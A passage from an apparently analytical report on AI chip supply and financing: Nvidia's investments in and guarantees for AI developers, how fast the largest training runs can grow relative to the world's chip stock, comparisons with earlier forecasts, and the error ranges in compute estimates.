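Anthropic's orders help pay for the development of TPUs, which Google DeepMind uses for its own models. This gives Google another reason to keep Anthropic supplied. It also means that sales to one laboratory can help finance a competitor's training runs, though Google doesn't publish figures showing how much they contribute.

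### A $10 billion investment, step by step

Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in a developer, which spends all of it on renting that maker's chips from a cloud company.

1. The developer pays the cloud company $10 billion in rent.
2. The cloud company uses part of the rent to pay for the maker's chips. The rest covers other equipment, the building, electricity, interest and its own profit.
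3. The maker keeps about 75% of its sales as gross profit and spends the other 25% on making the chips.

The maker's result depends on the share of the rent that reaches it in the second step.

| Share of rent that reaches the maker | Sales ($ billion) | Gross profit ($ billion) | Investment not recovered ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2.5 | 1.9 | 8.1 |
| 33% | 3.3 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| 50% | 5.0 | 3.8 | 6.2 |
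| 100% | 10.0 | 7.5 | 2.5 |

Even if all the rent reached the maker, the maker would still be $2.5 billion short, before research costs and taxes. Its accounts would nevertheless show $10 billion of extra revenue and $7.5 billion of gross profit, because the investment counts as an asset rather than an expense. Whether the deal pays off depends on what the stake is worth later and whether the developer keeps buying with money that didn't come from the maker.

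Based on the H100 prices given earlier, Nvidia plausibly receives between a third and a half of the rent on a chip leased at $2 an hour. Over a five-year lease, that rent comes to about $88,000 per chip, and the chip itself cost about $28,000, or 32% of that. If Nvidia also supplied the rest of the server and the network, it would receive up to $42,000, or 48%. At $4 an hour, both shares would halve because the cloud company would keep the increase.

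The example assumes that the developer spends the whole investment on the investor's chips, which it may not do. Anthropic's largest known contract is for TPUs, so some of Nvidia's $10 billion may well pay for a competitor's chips. But $10 billion of new capital can also make borrowing easier. If the developer borrowed another $20 billion and spent that on rent too, the sales in every row of the table would triple.

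A cloud company usually buys the chips up front and collects rent from the developer over several years, so the chipmaker may record the sale long before anyone knows whether the developer can pay the full rent.

### How much of the demand is Nvidia's own money?

A sale is weaker evidence that the buyer can pay when the seller has financed it. If a neocloud buys $1 billion of chips and Nvidia supplies $400 million of the money, we learn only that the neocloud could find $600 million and that Nvidia was willing to help. The chips exist either way, so the financing doesn't change estimates of the world's computing power, but it does change estimates of who could pay for the next training run without Nvidia's help.

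The correction for past sales is probably small. Nvidia's Data Center business took in about $581 billion between February 2024 and October 2026. Suppose Nvidia had paid the full $109.7 billion for its holdings in that time, and the companies had spent all of it on renting Nvidia's chips. If a third to a half of the rent had reached Nvidia, Nvidia would have financed 6 to 9% of those sales. This is probably too high for equity alone, because the holdings include gains in value and companies that rent few chips, such as the chip designer Marvell. But the estimate leaves out borrowing that Nvidia's support made possible.

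Future sales depend more on this support. The guarantees and conditional commitments total $150 billion, mostly for OpenAI's unfinished campus. Together with the holdings, Nvidia's backing totals about $260 billion, equal to 78% of its Data Center revenue in the four quarters to October 2026. That percentage measures Nvidia's exposure rather than the share of sales that Nvidia pays for.

Nvidia's mix of customers has also shifted away from hyperscalers. According to Tom's Hardware, sales to AI clouds, industrial firms and other enterprises grew 195% in a year, while sales to hyperscalers grew 71%. This raised the first group's share of Data Center revenue from about 31% to 44%. That group includes the neoclouds that depend most on Nvidia's support, but also many companies that do not need it.

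### Inflated demand and linked failures

Critics call these deals circular. NDTV's *The Bank Of Nvidia Is Becoming More 'Disciplined', 'Rigorous'* reports their argument that Nvidia's investments threaten to artificially inflate demand for AI and computing. A developer spending investors' money may order more chips than its customers will ever pay for. Other companies then see the orders and build more factories and data centres.

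Nvidia sells chips to CoreWeave, owns part of it and has agreed to buy its unsold computing capacity until April 2032, under an arrangement that began with a $6.3 billion order. CoreWeave has about $35 billion of debt, according to Observer. NDTV reports that its shares have fallen more than 70% from their peak and that its bonds trade at distressed prices. If CoreWeave lost its customers, Nvidia would lose a buyer and part of the value of its stake, and would have to pay for capacity that nobody else wanted.

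The same could happen with OpenAI on a much larger scale. The $105 billion guarantee equals about seven months of Nvidia's free cash flow at the October rate. Nvidia could probably recover part of any loss by finding another tenant for the campus, but OpenAI would be most likely to default when demand for computing was weak everywhere. Nvidia has also committed to buy $390 billion of supplies, mostly memory and manufacturing capacity. Tom's Hardware reports that $203 billion of this falls in fiscal 2028. A fall in chip sales could therefore leave Nvidia simultaneously facing unpaid customer bills, guarantees to honour and components it no longer needed.

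Nvidia says the risk is small compared with the business it creates. Kress told investors in August that "our risk is limited" and that partners' systems could serve other customers if their plans changed. The amounts partly support her. The $10 billion for Anthropic is less than a tenth of one quarter's Data Center revenue, and Nvidia paid shareholders almost three times as much that quarter.

The stronger part of the reply is that AI developers now have their own customers. Estrada (2026) quotes an analyst, Ives, who said after Nvidia's August results that "monetization is happening quicker than expected", though he added that concerns about debt were not going away. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure. Payments from its customers could have covered that spending without any money from Nvidia. The whole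 private placement is only about a tenth of Anthropic's reserves.

OpenAI's expected revenue for 2026 would cover only 70% of its planned spending on computing. Investors have to cover the difference, so its demand depends partly on their confidence. This makes its orders less secure than Anthropic's, but not artificial, because investors other than Nvidia have also put in large sums.

Staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission are also looking into possible accounting problems at Nvidia, though it isn't known which ones, according to reports cited in Dina (2026), *SEC examines Nvidia accounting as shares log longest slide since 2008*. The inquiry is at an early stage and may end without charges, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia faces US accounting probe amid deepening turmoil*. Business Today's *US SEC launches probe into potential accounting issues at Nvidia* reports that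 critics think the financing deals can obscure the quality of Nvidia's revenue, and that the company has delayed its full quarterly report while a board committee completes a review. Analysts who start from Nvidia's reported sales have a reason to watch the outcome, although none of this is evidence that the company has overstated them.

### Tighter terms since November 2026

Kress became interim chief executive when Jensen Huang resigned in November, and she has told investors that Nvidia will choose more carefully whom it supports. She wants to know whether financially weaker customers have found users for the chips they are buying. Observer reports that Nvidia will concentrate on helping partners obtain land, power and buildings. It also reports that Nvidia's commitments to neoclouds take effect only if they arrange their own financing and the computing capacity works. If a partner misses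 its deadlines, Kress said, "our guarantee doesn't exist anymore". She presented these conditions as already in place.

Nvidia's conditional commitments to neoclouds fell from $36 billion to $32 billion in the October quarter, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Signals AI Financing Flywheel Will Continue, But ‘Disciplined’*. Nvidia is unlikely to end these commitments completely. Daniel Newman, head of the research firm Futurum Group, calls neoclouds Nvidia's "biggest sustained bet" because they give it large customers that are unlikely to design competing chips.

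If Nvidia cuts its support, it will affect some of the seven companies that could pay for Run B more than others. Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta buy chips mainly with money from their own businesses, and might get more chips if neoclouds bought fewer. Anthropic could easily do without Nvidia's $10 billion. OpenAI has more to lose, because most of the money Nvidia has guaranteed is for OpenAI's Ohio campus.

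## How long can training runs grow faster than the chip supply?

The largest training run can grow faster than the world's stock of AI chips only by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI estimates that training compute grows about fivefold a year, while the computing power sold each quarter has recently grown about 2.5-fold a year. Run A would have occupied 1% of the chips running at the end of 2025. Starting from that share, if the largest run grew fivefold a year and the stock grew 2.5-fold, one run would need every chip in the world by August 2032, so runs have to start growing more slowly before then.

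### The share formula

future share = present share × (growth of the run ÷ growth of the stock)^years

Both growth rates are yearly multiples. The formula also works for a developer's whole fleet, and Epoch AI applies it to the two leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic. Suppose they together have 20% of the world's computing power, slightly more than they probably had at the end of 2025. If their fleets quadruple every year while the world's stock triples, their share grows by a third each year. It doubles in 2.4 years, passes 80% within five years and reaches 100% after 5.6 years.

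Those rates describe 2025, and the stock has probably grown more slowly since. Chip makers delivered about 13 million H100e in 2025. If they deliver 2.5 times as many in 2026, the stock will grow from 20 million to 52.5 million, or 2.6-fold. If the stock kept growing at that rate and the two developers' fleets kept quadrupling each year, their share of the stock would double in 1.6 years and reach 100% in less than four years.

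It is less certain that their fleets are still quadrupling. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that compute spending was growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Newer chips provide more computing power per dollar, so the fleets could be growing faster than spending, but rental prices rose sharply in 2026. OpenAI forecasts a data centre capacity in the "low double-digit" gigawatts for 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts, its capacity will have grown 2.5-fold a year since the end of 2025, compared with threefold a year before then.

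### From a fleet to a single run

A run's share of the world's chips is the developer's share multiplied by the fraction of the developer's fleet that the run uses. OpenAI had about 11% of the world's running chips at the end of 2025, and Run A would have used 9% of OpenAI's fleet, which gives the 1% above.

Both factors can rise, but neither can get close to 100% in practice. A developer that had 20% of the world's chips and used half of them for one run would be using 10% of the total. That is a more realistic ceiling than the whole stock, and it is the share Run B would have needed at the end of 2025.

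The table shows when a run that starts at 1% at the end of 2025 would reach 10% and 100%. The growth rates for runs are Epoch AI's estimate and the two ends of its range. For the stock, 2.5 is the recent growth in sales, 3 is the growth in 2025, and 3.3 is the average since 2022 in Epoch AI's *AI chip production*.

| Run grows each year | Stock grows each year | Run reaches 10% | Run reaches 100% |
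|---|---|---|---|
| 6-fold | 2.5-fold | August 2028 | April 2031 |
| 5-fold | 2.5-fold | April 2029 | August 2032 |
| 5-fold | 3-fold | mid-2030 | January 2035 |
| 4-fold | 2.5-fold | November 2030 | October 2035 |
| 4-fold | 3-fold | January 2034 | January 2042 |
| 4-fold | 3.3-fold | late 2037 | late 2049 |

The date at which a run reaches 10% varies by nine years across growth rates that are all plausible readings of the same data. The date is so sensitive because it depends on the ratio of the runs' growth rate to the stock's. If runs grow fourfold a year, raising the stock's growth from 3 to 3.3 times a year cuts the yearly growth in a run's share from 33% to 21% and delays the 10% mark by almost four years.

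The starting share matters less. If a developer had secretly completed a run at the end of 2025 that used 2.4% of the world's chips, the dates in the second row would be about 15 months earlier.

Longer runs would delay all these dates, because the table assumes that five times the compute takes five times the chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* notes that the largest runs have become 1.4 times longer each year and finds that the computing speed they required grew only 3.4-fold a year. At that rate, with the stock growing 2.5-fold a year, the run would reach 10% of the stock in mid-2033 instead of April 2029. But if a 90-day run became 1.4 times longer each year, it would last almost a year after four years, and a rival with newer chips could probably overtake a run that long.

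### When the spare chips run out

Headroom is Epoch AI's term for the chips that frontier developers don't yet use. As long as there is headroom, a developer can grow faster than the chip industry by outbidding other users. Anthropic's lease of Colossus 1 is an example. Outbidding others can be slow and expensive because long contracts cover many of those chips, but it doesn't require chip makers to produce more.

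Once the leading developers have most of the chips, their fleets can grow only as fast as the total stock. A single run could still grow faster for a while by using a larger share of its developer's fleet. Going from 10% of the fleet to 50% could make the run five times larger, on top of the fleet's own growth. Once that share stopped rising, the run could grow no faster than the chip supply. The step from Run A to Run B would take two and a half years at 2.5-fold growth a year, compared with about 17 months at fivefold growth.

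The alternative is to produce chips faster, which takes much more money. Epoch AI expects worldwide capital spending on AI to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of world output or 3% of US GDP. It calculates that if training runs could no longer use a growing share of the chip supply, fourfold annual growth would require this spending to more than double every year, even though chips keep getting cheaper for the same performance.

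Epoch AI says chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year. At that rate, fourfold growth in computing power takes 3.1 times the money. The improvement was larger in 2025, when hyperscalers' capex grew 70% and the amount of new computing power grew 2.7-fold. That suggests about 1.6 times as much computing power per dollar, in which case fourfold growth takes 2.5 times the money.

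Even if spending only doubled each year, it would rise from $1 trillion in 2027 to $8 trillion in 2030, nearly a quarter of today's US GDP. Epoch AI concludes that this would be feasible only if AI had started to speed up economic growth dramatically. The argument against fourfold annual growth is convincing, but it also casts doubt on the 2.5-fold annual growth in supply that our table assumes. To sustain that, spending would have to grow by roughly 60% to 90% a year, reaching $4 trillion to $7 trillion in 2030.

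Financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle, according to an August 2026 analysis based on Anthropic's build-out and listed in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. But capital spending already takes up most of the hyperscalers' operating profits, so it can't keep growing faster than those profits without more borrowing or new investors.

The stock of AI computing power would keep growing for years even if spending on chips stopped growing. After a period in which the stock grew 2.5-fold a year, the latest year's chips make up 60% of it. If companies then spent the same amount every year and chips improved by 30% a year, the stock would grow by 78% in the first year, 57% in the second and 47% in the third. Epoch AI therefore expects computing power to grow more slowly, but sees no reason to expect AI progress to stop abruptly.

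### What suppliers can deliver

Nvidia's orders from its suppliers give some idea of how fast chip sales can grow. Its supply commitments rose from $119 billion at the end of April 2026 to $279 billion in July and $390 billion in October, according to Tom's Hardware. Nvidia attributed the latest increase mainly to multiyear contracts for memory. Demand still exceeds supply, and the company may pay suppliers in advance to help them expand.

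Nvidia expects its revenue to grow by about 75% in fiscal 2028, up from an earlier forecast of 70%. Its results so far and its forecast for the current quarter suggest revenue of about $420 billion in fiscal 2027, so 75% growth would bring it to around $735 billion. At the gross margin Nvidia expects, the products behind that revenue would cost about $200 billion to make. The company has committed to $203 billion of purchases for fiscal 2028, so it seems to have ordered nearly everything it needs for 75% growth, but not enough to grow much faster.

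If chips are 30% more cost-effective, 75% more revenue would mean selling about 2.3 times as much computing power. Nvidia's planned price increases would lower that figure. Its forecast therefore fits chip sales growing 2 to 2.5-fold much better than fourfold.

In *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) expected high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging to limit the supply of AI chips through 2027. AI chips need both high-bandwidth memory, which manufacturers make by stacking memory chips, and advanced packaging, which connects this memory closely to the processor. Dean estimated that suppliers could double their capacity for each every year, but that newer designs would be harder to make, so the amount of silicon that makers could turn into AI chips would grow 1.65-fold a year. Better chips would multiply this growth by 1.35, so new computing power would grow about 2.2-fold a year.

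Supply has grown somewhat faster than that so far, but Dean expected a tighter limit after 2027. In 2023, AI chips used at most 3% of the most advanced production lines at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most of them. By 2027 the share could approach 40%, leaving less capacity to take over from phones and other products. Dean expected growth in chip production to fall to about 1.25-fold a year. If chips kept improving at the same rate, new computing power would then grow only 1.7-fold a year.

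Electricity limits the computing power of single sites more than it limits the total supply. The record for power capacity at one data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, which is 2.3-fold growth a year, according to Epoch AI. Because newer chips use less electricity for the same work, the record for computing power at one site has grown faster, at about 3.3-fold a year. The largest training runs have grown faster still, so developers will eventually have to spread them over several sites.

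*Trends in AI Supercomputers* describes power as the most likely constraint on the 9-gigawatt machine it projects for 2030. The machine would need as much electricity as nine nuclear reactors produce, more than any existing industrial site uses. In 90 days at 40% utilisation, it could complete a run of about 6e28 FLOP, twelve times the compute of Run B.

Larger sites also take longer to build. xAI built the first part of Colossus in 122 days, but Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives one to two years as the usual time for a cluster that size. Data centres above one gigawatt typically take several years. Meta's Hyperion site, planned for more than 1.5 gigawatts, has a lead time of four to five years. A developer planning a 2030 run may therefore have to commit to the building before it knows how well its 2027 models have sold. The power record kept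 doubling every ten months up to September 2026, so this effect has not yet visibly slowed the largest projects.

### Cotra's spending cap

Forecasters have used spending limits, shares of the chip stock and supply estimates to predict the size of future training runs. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published an influential forecast of when transformative AI might become affordable. She assumed that the most expensive run would cost $1 billion in 2025 (in 2020 dollars), and that the cost would then double every two years until it reached 1% of the richest country's GDP. She also assumed that a dollar would buy 4e17 FLOP in 2025 and that this amount would double every two and a half years.

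Together these numbers give a largest run of 4e26 FLOP in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, released that July, took 5e26 FLOP to train, and a run of that size costs $0.6 billion to $1 billion in lost hardware value or rent. The forecast, made five years earlier, was close, although in 2022 Cotra had lowered her estimate of the chance of a billion-dollar run by 2025.

Her assumptions for the years after 2025 look too cautious. They imply that the largest run grows about 1.9-fold a year, reaches 9e27 FLOP in 2030 and hits the spending cap in the early 2040s. The cost of frontier runs grew 2.4-fold a year up to 2023, and OpenAI and Anthropic have increased their compute spending even faster. But we know of no run larger than Grok 4, so we can't yet say that the largest run has grown faster than she forecast.

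Spending on training runs is far below the 1% cap, which would be about $330 billion today. Renting the chips for Run B at $2 an hour each costs about 2% of that. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan project get* reports that the Manhattan Project cost 0.4% of US GDP at its peak, and that NASA received 0.8% at the peak of the Apollo programme. Spending at the Apollo rate, about $244 billion a year, for three years would buy enough chips for a 100-day run of 1.2e29 FLOP.

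Worldwide spending on AI chips and data centres has already passed 1% of US GDP. Cotra's limit doesn't apply to this total, because she set it for a single training run and the total serves many users and purposes. But spending on this scale does suggest that investors will support a much larger AI industry than the Apollo comparison would have led us to expect.

### Davidson's share of the world's chips

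Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, published a model of AI progress in 2023 that treats the largest training run's share of the world's chips as a separate variable. In his model, the run's effective size depends on that share, how much the world spends on AI chips, how much computing a dollar buys, and how efficient the training methods are.

This separation is useful because the fraction of chips used in the largest run can change much faster than the total stock. A developer can reassign chips within weeks, while a new chip factory takes years to build. In Davidson's model, a run that used only 1% of the stock can grow fivefold without any new chips. The same sudden increase would look implausible in a model with only a spending limit.

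The known data since 2023 do not show such a jump. Run A's share of the running stock fell from 2.4% in March 2025 to 0.5% in September 2026, because the stock grew and no larger run became known. If the largest run had grown fivefold a year from Grok 4's release in July 2025, it would have reached about 3.3e27 FLOP by September 2026 and occupied about 3% of the stock. Both the 0.5% and 3% shares are compatible with what outsiders know.

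### Epoch AI's limits for 2030

In *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* (2024), Epoch AI examined whether power, chip production, training data or latency would stop runs from growing fourfold a year. Latency, the time data takes to travel between chips, sets a minimum duration for each training step. Epoch AI concluded that a run of 2e29 FLOP, 40 times as much as Run B, would probably be feasible by 2030.

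| Constraint | What could be available by 2030 | Largest run it allows (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1–5 gigawatts | 1e28 to 3e29 |
| Power across several sites | 2–45 gigawatts | 2e28 to 2e30 |
| Chips for training | 100 million H100e | 9e29 |

The chip figures come from a summary by The Decoder, a German news site, which reports that data was the most uncertain constraint in the study. On current trends, developers would run out of new text in about five years. Images, video and audio could triple the available data, and synthetic data could add more.

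*Can AI scaling continue through 2030* assumes that the compute used in the largest training runs grows fourfold a year, and actual growth matched that until mid-2025. Starting from GPT-4's 2.1e25 FLOP in March 2023, this rate gives 5.3e26 FLOP by July 2025, almost exactly the estimate for Grok 4. For September 2026, it gives about 2.7e27 FLOP, five times the largest publicly known run.

The chip estimate now looks low. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the world's delivered stock will reach 100 million H100e in autumn 2027, more than two years before 2030, though that total covers all uses and not just training. The estimate of 9e29 FLOP assumes that each chip performs about three times as many operations as an H100 does in our 90-day run at 16 bits. Under our assumptions, the 2e29 FLOP run would take 65 million H100e, most of the 100 million.

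The study estimated what was technically possible but left open whether anyone would pay for it. At $2 an hour each, renting 65 million H100e for 90 days would cost about $280 billion. That is close to Cotra's cap, although cheaper computing would lower the cost by 2030.

### The AI 2027 forecast

Dean's forecast is part of AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI systems take over most AI research within about two years. Dean predicted that the world's stock of AI chips would grow 2.25-fold a year, to 100 million H100e by December 2027, and that the leading developer would have 15 to 20% of it. He modeled that developer on OpenAI, so we can compare many of his numbers directly with OpenAI's.

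| | Dean's forecast | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Stock at the end of 2024 | 8.5 million H100e | 6.7 million |
| Stock at the end of 2025 | 18 million H100e | 20 million |
| Stock at the end of 2026 | 40 million H100e | about 52 million at recent growth |
| Leader's compute cost, 2025 | $16 billion | $16.3 billion (OpenAI) |
| Leader's compute cost, 2026 | $40 billion | $50 billion planned (OpenAI) |
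| Leader's revenue, 2025 | $14 billion | $13 billion (OpenAI) |
| Leader's revenue, 2026 | $45 billion | $35 billion expected (OpenAI) |
| Largest run finished by February 2026 | 4e27 FLOP | 5e26 known |

Dean overestimated the initial number of chips and underestimated growth, and the two errors nearly cancelled out by the end of 2025. Dean was also about right on the leader's share, expecting around 9% between July 2025 and February 2026, when OpenAI had 11% of the running chips in December. Dean's forecast that the leader will have about 10 gigawatts at the end of 2027 is similar to OpenAI's own plan.

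The forecast for training runs does much worse against the public record. It includes runs of 1e27 FLOP ending in May 2025, 4e27 FLOP ending in February 2026 and 2e28 FLOP ending in March 2027. The largest known run is half the size of the first run in the forecast. Developers may have kept larger runs secret, but the assumptions about how they use their chips also look doubtful. Dean assigned 40% of the leading developer's compute to training runs in 2024 and 4% to research experiments. Epoch AI estimates that the final training runs of the models OpenAI released that year accounted for only about 7% of OpenAI's compute spending.

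Part of this difference comes from definitions, because Dean's 40% also includes reinforcement learning and attempts at models that OpenAI had not released. Even so, the comparison shows that a forecaster can predict the chip supply and the leader's share and budget quite accurately and still be very wrong about the size of the largest run.

### Is the largest run still a good measure?

Some researchers think that the largest run matters less than it used to. *Epoch AI's top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* points out that OpenAI used most of its chips in 2024 for work other than inference or training runs. GPT-5's training run was probably smaller than GPT-4.5's, although developing GPT-5 took more computing overall. If developers make progress mainly through many experiments, small runs and generated data, their models can improve quickly while the largest run hardly grows.

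Dean expected this shift to go much further. In the scenario, initial training on large amounts of text falls from 60% of the leading company's training compute in 2024 to 5% by the end of 2027, as the company keeps improving a large model it has already trained. Experiments rise from 4% to 35% of all its compute. One run's share of the world's chips peaks at about 5% in 2026 and then declines, long before it would be limited by the chip supply.

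If a new method halves the compute needed for a certain result, a developer can train an equally good model with half the chips, or use all the chips to train a better one. Training the better model makes sense only if the improvement is worth more than the developer could earn by using the spare chips elsewhere. That alternative is getting more valuable. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), demand for model-generated text appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it.

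A developer's total R&D compute may therefore be a better measure of how fast its models can improve. But the chip supply would limit growth in total R&D compute sooner than growth in a single training run. OpenAI already used about half of its computing power for R&D in 2025, so that amount could at most double without a larger fleet, and only if OpenAI stopped serving customers. A single run that uses 10% of a fleet can grow fivefold before it uses half the fleet.

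## How wrong could these estimates be?

We estimate that Run A's share of the world's running chips was 1% at the end of 2025, but it could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.4% to 2.3%. At $2 per chip-hour, we calculate that its rent was $0.7 billion, but it could have been anywhere from $0.3 billion to $1.6 billion. Most of the answers about who could pay for Run A hold across these ranges, but several about Run B do not.

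### How errors combine

We calculate Run A's share of the chips running worldwide by dividing its compute by the work one chip does in 90 days, which depends on utilisation, and then dividing by the number of running chips. An error in any of these estimates carries over into the share. Suppose we know the compute to within a factor of 2, meaning we are 90% confident that the true value lies between half and twice our estimate. Suppose also that, with the same confidence, we know the number of running chips to within a factor of 1.5 and utilisation to within a factor of 1.3.

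If all three errors made our estimate too low, the true share would be 2 × 1.5 × 1.3 = 3.9 times our estimate. That is unlikely if the errors are independent, meaning that knowing one wouldn't help us predict the others.

1. Take the natural logarithm of each factor, because logarithms turn multiplication into addition. This gives 0.693, 0.405 and 0.262.
2. Square these numbers and add them: 0.480 + 0.164 + 0.069 = 0.713.
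3. Take the square root, 0.84, and convert it back from a logarithm: e^0.84 is about 2.3.

Dividing and multiplying 1% by 2.3 gives a range of 0.4% to 2.3%. Because the errors are squared, the largest one dominates, and the error in the compute estimate alone accounts for two thirds of the total.

We can calculate the range for the rent in nearly the same way, using the rental price instead of the world's stock of chips. If we know the price to within a factor of 1.5, an estimate of $2 an hour means a price between $1.33 and $3, and the combined factor is again 2.3. At the late-2026 price of $2.74 an hour, the rent is $0.96 billion, with a range of $0.4 billion to $2.2 billion.

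The largest of these errors arises only because Run A stands for Grok 4. Run B's size is fixed by definition, so its errors combine to a factor of only 1.6. Within that margin, its share of the chips at the end of 2025 was 6% to 16%, and its rent at $2.74 an hour is $5.9 billion to $15.6 billion.

### Letting a computer draw the errors

Monte Carlo simulation estimates a range of uncertainty by repeating the calculation with randomly drawn inputs. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) uses the 5th and 95th percentiles of the results as the ends of its 90% range.

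For example, Epoch AI estimates Anthropic's fleet at the end of 2024 from the company's cloud spending, which press reports put at $2.5 billion in 2024 and $6.8 billion in 2025. From the growth between those years, Epoch AI infers that Anthropic was spending at a rate of $3.58 billion a year when 2024 ended ($2.73 billion to $4.47 billion). It divides this by a price of $1.95 per H100e-hour ($1.51 to $2.52) and gets 209,000 H100e (145,000 to 298,000). The rule of squares gives almost the same range as Epoch AI's simulation, 146,000 to 298,000.

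A single error factor applied in both directions can't describe the uncertainty when an estimate depends on a yes-or-no question. Epoch AI thought there was a 33% chance that some of the second batch of chips at Colossus 2 was running by the end of 2025. In two thirds of the simulated draws, none of those chips are assigned to SpaceXAI, and in the rest, up to 278,000 H100e are added to its total. The resulting range is 587,000 to 787,000 H100e, or from 8% below the estimate of 635,000 to 24% above it.

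### When one mistake causes another

Errors are often linked, and correlation measures how strongly on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no link. If each pair of the three errors in our example had a correlation of 0.5, and all three errors pushed the share in the same direction, the combined factor would rise from 2.3 to 3.1. Run A's share could then be anywhere from 0.3% to 3.1%.

Linked errors can also cancel. Suppose an analyst estimates a run's compute from its chip-hours, assuming 40% utilisation when the true figure was 30%. The compute estimate is then a third too high. But if we convert it back into chips and assume 40% again, we get the right number of chips, because we have multiplied and divided by the same wrong figure. If utilisation contributed to the error in Grok 4's compute in this way, the combined factor falls slightly, to 2.1.

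When analysts add estimates together, independent errors partly cancel out, but shared errors do not. Epoch AI estimates that Google had 4.25 million to 5.85 million H100e at the end of 2025, treating errors in the numbers of Nvidia chips and TPUs as independent. If both numbers were always too high or too low together, the range would be 4.0 million to 6.1 million. Epoch AI acknowledges that the errors could go in the same direction or in opposite directions. An error about Google's total spending would push both numbers the same way, but if Google bought more TPUs than analysts think, it probably bought fewer Nvidia chips.

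### Which errors matter most

| Source of error | Plausible size | Effect on share of chips | Effect on rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A larger run that nobody has disclosed | 6.6 times Run A | up to 6.6 times higher | up to 6.6 times higher |
| Compute of a known run | factor of 2 | factor of 2 | factor of 2 |
| Training at 8 bits instead of 16 | half the chip-hours | down to half | down to half |
| A run of 180 days instead of 90 | half the chips | down to half | none |
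| World's running stock | factor of 1.5 | factor of 1.5 | none |
| Rental price | factor of 1.5 | none | factor of 1.5 |
| Utilisation | factor of 1.3 | factor of 1.3 | factor of 1.3 |

The first row assumes that the largest run kept growing fivefold a year from Grok 4's release until September 2026. This assumption matters only for estimating the largest run overall, known or unknown. For the largest known run, the compute estimate is the main source of uncertainty. If we knew Run A's compute exactly, the uncertainty in its share would fall from a factor of 2.3 to 1.6, while knowing utilisation exactly would lower it only to 2.2.

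The factor of 1.3 for utilisation covers a range of 31% to 52%, which suits ordinary pre-training on unrestricted hardware. That range is too narrow for a model trained with a lot of reinforcement learning, which could raise the number of chips by 60% in the earlier example.

A mistake about what a price covers can be larger than most of the errors in the table. Run A costs $0.58 billion in lost hardware value and electricity, but equipping it costs $6.8 billion, about twelve times as much. An analyst who compares one company's rent with another's purchase price will be misled even if both figures are exact.

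By contrast, errors in the chip count that sound large may make little difference to a run's share. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) for its data on chip owners records that Oracle's Nvidia chips were counted twice, once under Oracle and again under all other owners, which inflated the world total by about 1 million H100e, or 5%. An error of that size would change Run A's share from 1% to 0.95%.

### Conclusions that hold and conclusions that don't

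The world had enough chips for many runs the size of Run A. Even in the worst case for all three errors, one such run would have used 3.9% of the chips running at the end of 2025, so 25 could have run at the same time. All seven companies identified earlier could also afford to rent the chips for one. The highest estimate of the rent, $2.2 billion, is 13% of what Amazon spent on Nvidia's products in a year, and Amazon spent the least of the seven.

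The seven could probably pay for Run B too, though with less money left over. Run B's upper estimate of $15.6 billion is 31% of OpenAI's planned computing budget for 2026, about 78% of SpaceX's spending on chips and around 90% of Amazon's. Amazon and SpaceX would have to use other funds for whatever they could no longer buy.

Whether a particular company could spare the *chips* for Run B is much less certain. A developer that commits no more than half its fleet to the run needs about 3.2 million H100e in total, and the error in utilisation alone makes the range 2.5 million to 4.2 million. Anthropic's expected fleet of about 3.1 million is within that range. OpenAI's expected 5.2 million is above it, but tripling the low end of its 2025 estimate gives only 3.75 million, which is within the range. Both would have enough in every case if they trained at 8 bits.

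The answer for Chinese developers is just as uncertain, even for Run A. The run would require a fleet of between 250,000 and 420,000 H100e, and a company with a quarter of China's known chips had about 290,000, which is within that range.

The closer two developers' estimates are, the less certain their ranking is. OpenAI had an estimated 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025, only 10% more than Google DeepMind's 1.58 million, and DeepMind's estimate has a wide range. If the errors are independent, there is nearly a 40% chance that DeepMind had more than OpenAI, and an 8% chance that Anthropic did. Epoch AI considers it almost certain that OpenAI had more computing power than Anthropic, partly because OpenAI had raised about 50% more money.

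### What H100e leaves out

Even an accurate count in H100e could mislead, because chips are compared only by their rated peak speed. Nvidia's H200 counts as one H100e, although it has 76% more memory than the H100. The B300 has about 100 gigabytes more memory than the B200, but in NVL72 racks both count as roughly 2.5 H100e. Customers pay more for the newer chip in each pair, so they evidently value something that H100e doesn't measure.

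Memory matters because a model that fits on fewer chips needs less communication between them. Epoch AI considers the conversion most accurate for training, but this holds more for pre-training than for reinforcement learning, which depends more on memory speed.

Slow links between chips can also slow pre-training. The H800 counts as one H100e despite its slower links, but at 25% utilisation it would do only five eighths of the work of an H100 at 40%. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* lists the gap between theoretical performance and usefulness for large-scale training as one limitation of its data.

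Epoch AI also mentions software stability. A developer that has spent years tuning its programs for Nvidia's chips can't expect the same results on another maker's hardware straight away. Faults and poorly tuned programs lower utilisation without changing the H100e figure.

These differences affect comparisons between developers more than they affect the world total. About 540,000 of Anthropic's 1.19 million H100e at the end of 2025 were Trainium2 chips, while OpenAI used almost only Nvidia chips. If Trainium2 does a fifth less training per H100e than Nvidia's chips, Anthropic's fleet would be equivalent to about 1.08 million H100e for training, and OpenAI's lead would grow from 46% to 61%. Trainium2 could also do more training per H100e than Nvidia's chips, since Anthropic may have adapted its software very well to chips it uses in such numbers.

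### Fleet estimates from 2025, checked in 2026

Dean published estimates of the main AI chip fleets in April 2025, and Epoch AI later estimated the same fleets with better data. Both columns refer to the end of 2024. The Google and Meta figures cover all the chips these companies owned, and Dean's figures for them are calculated from his estimates of each company's share of the world total.

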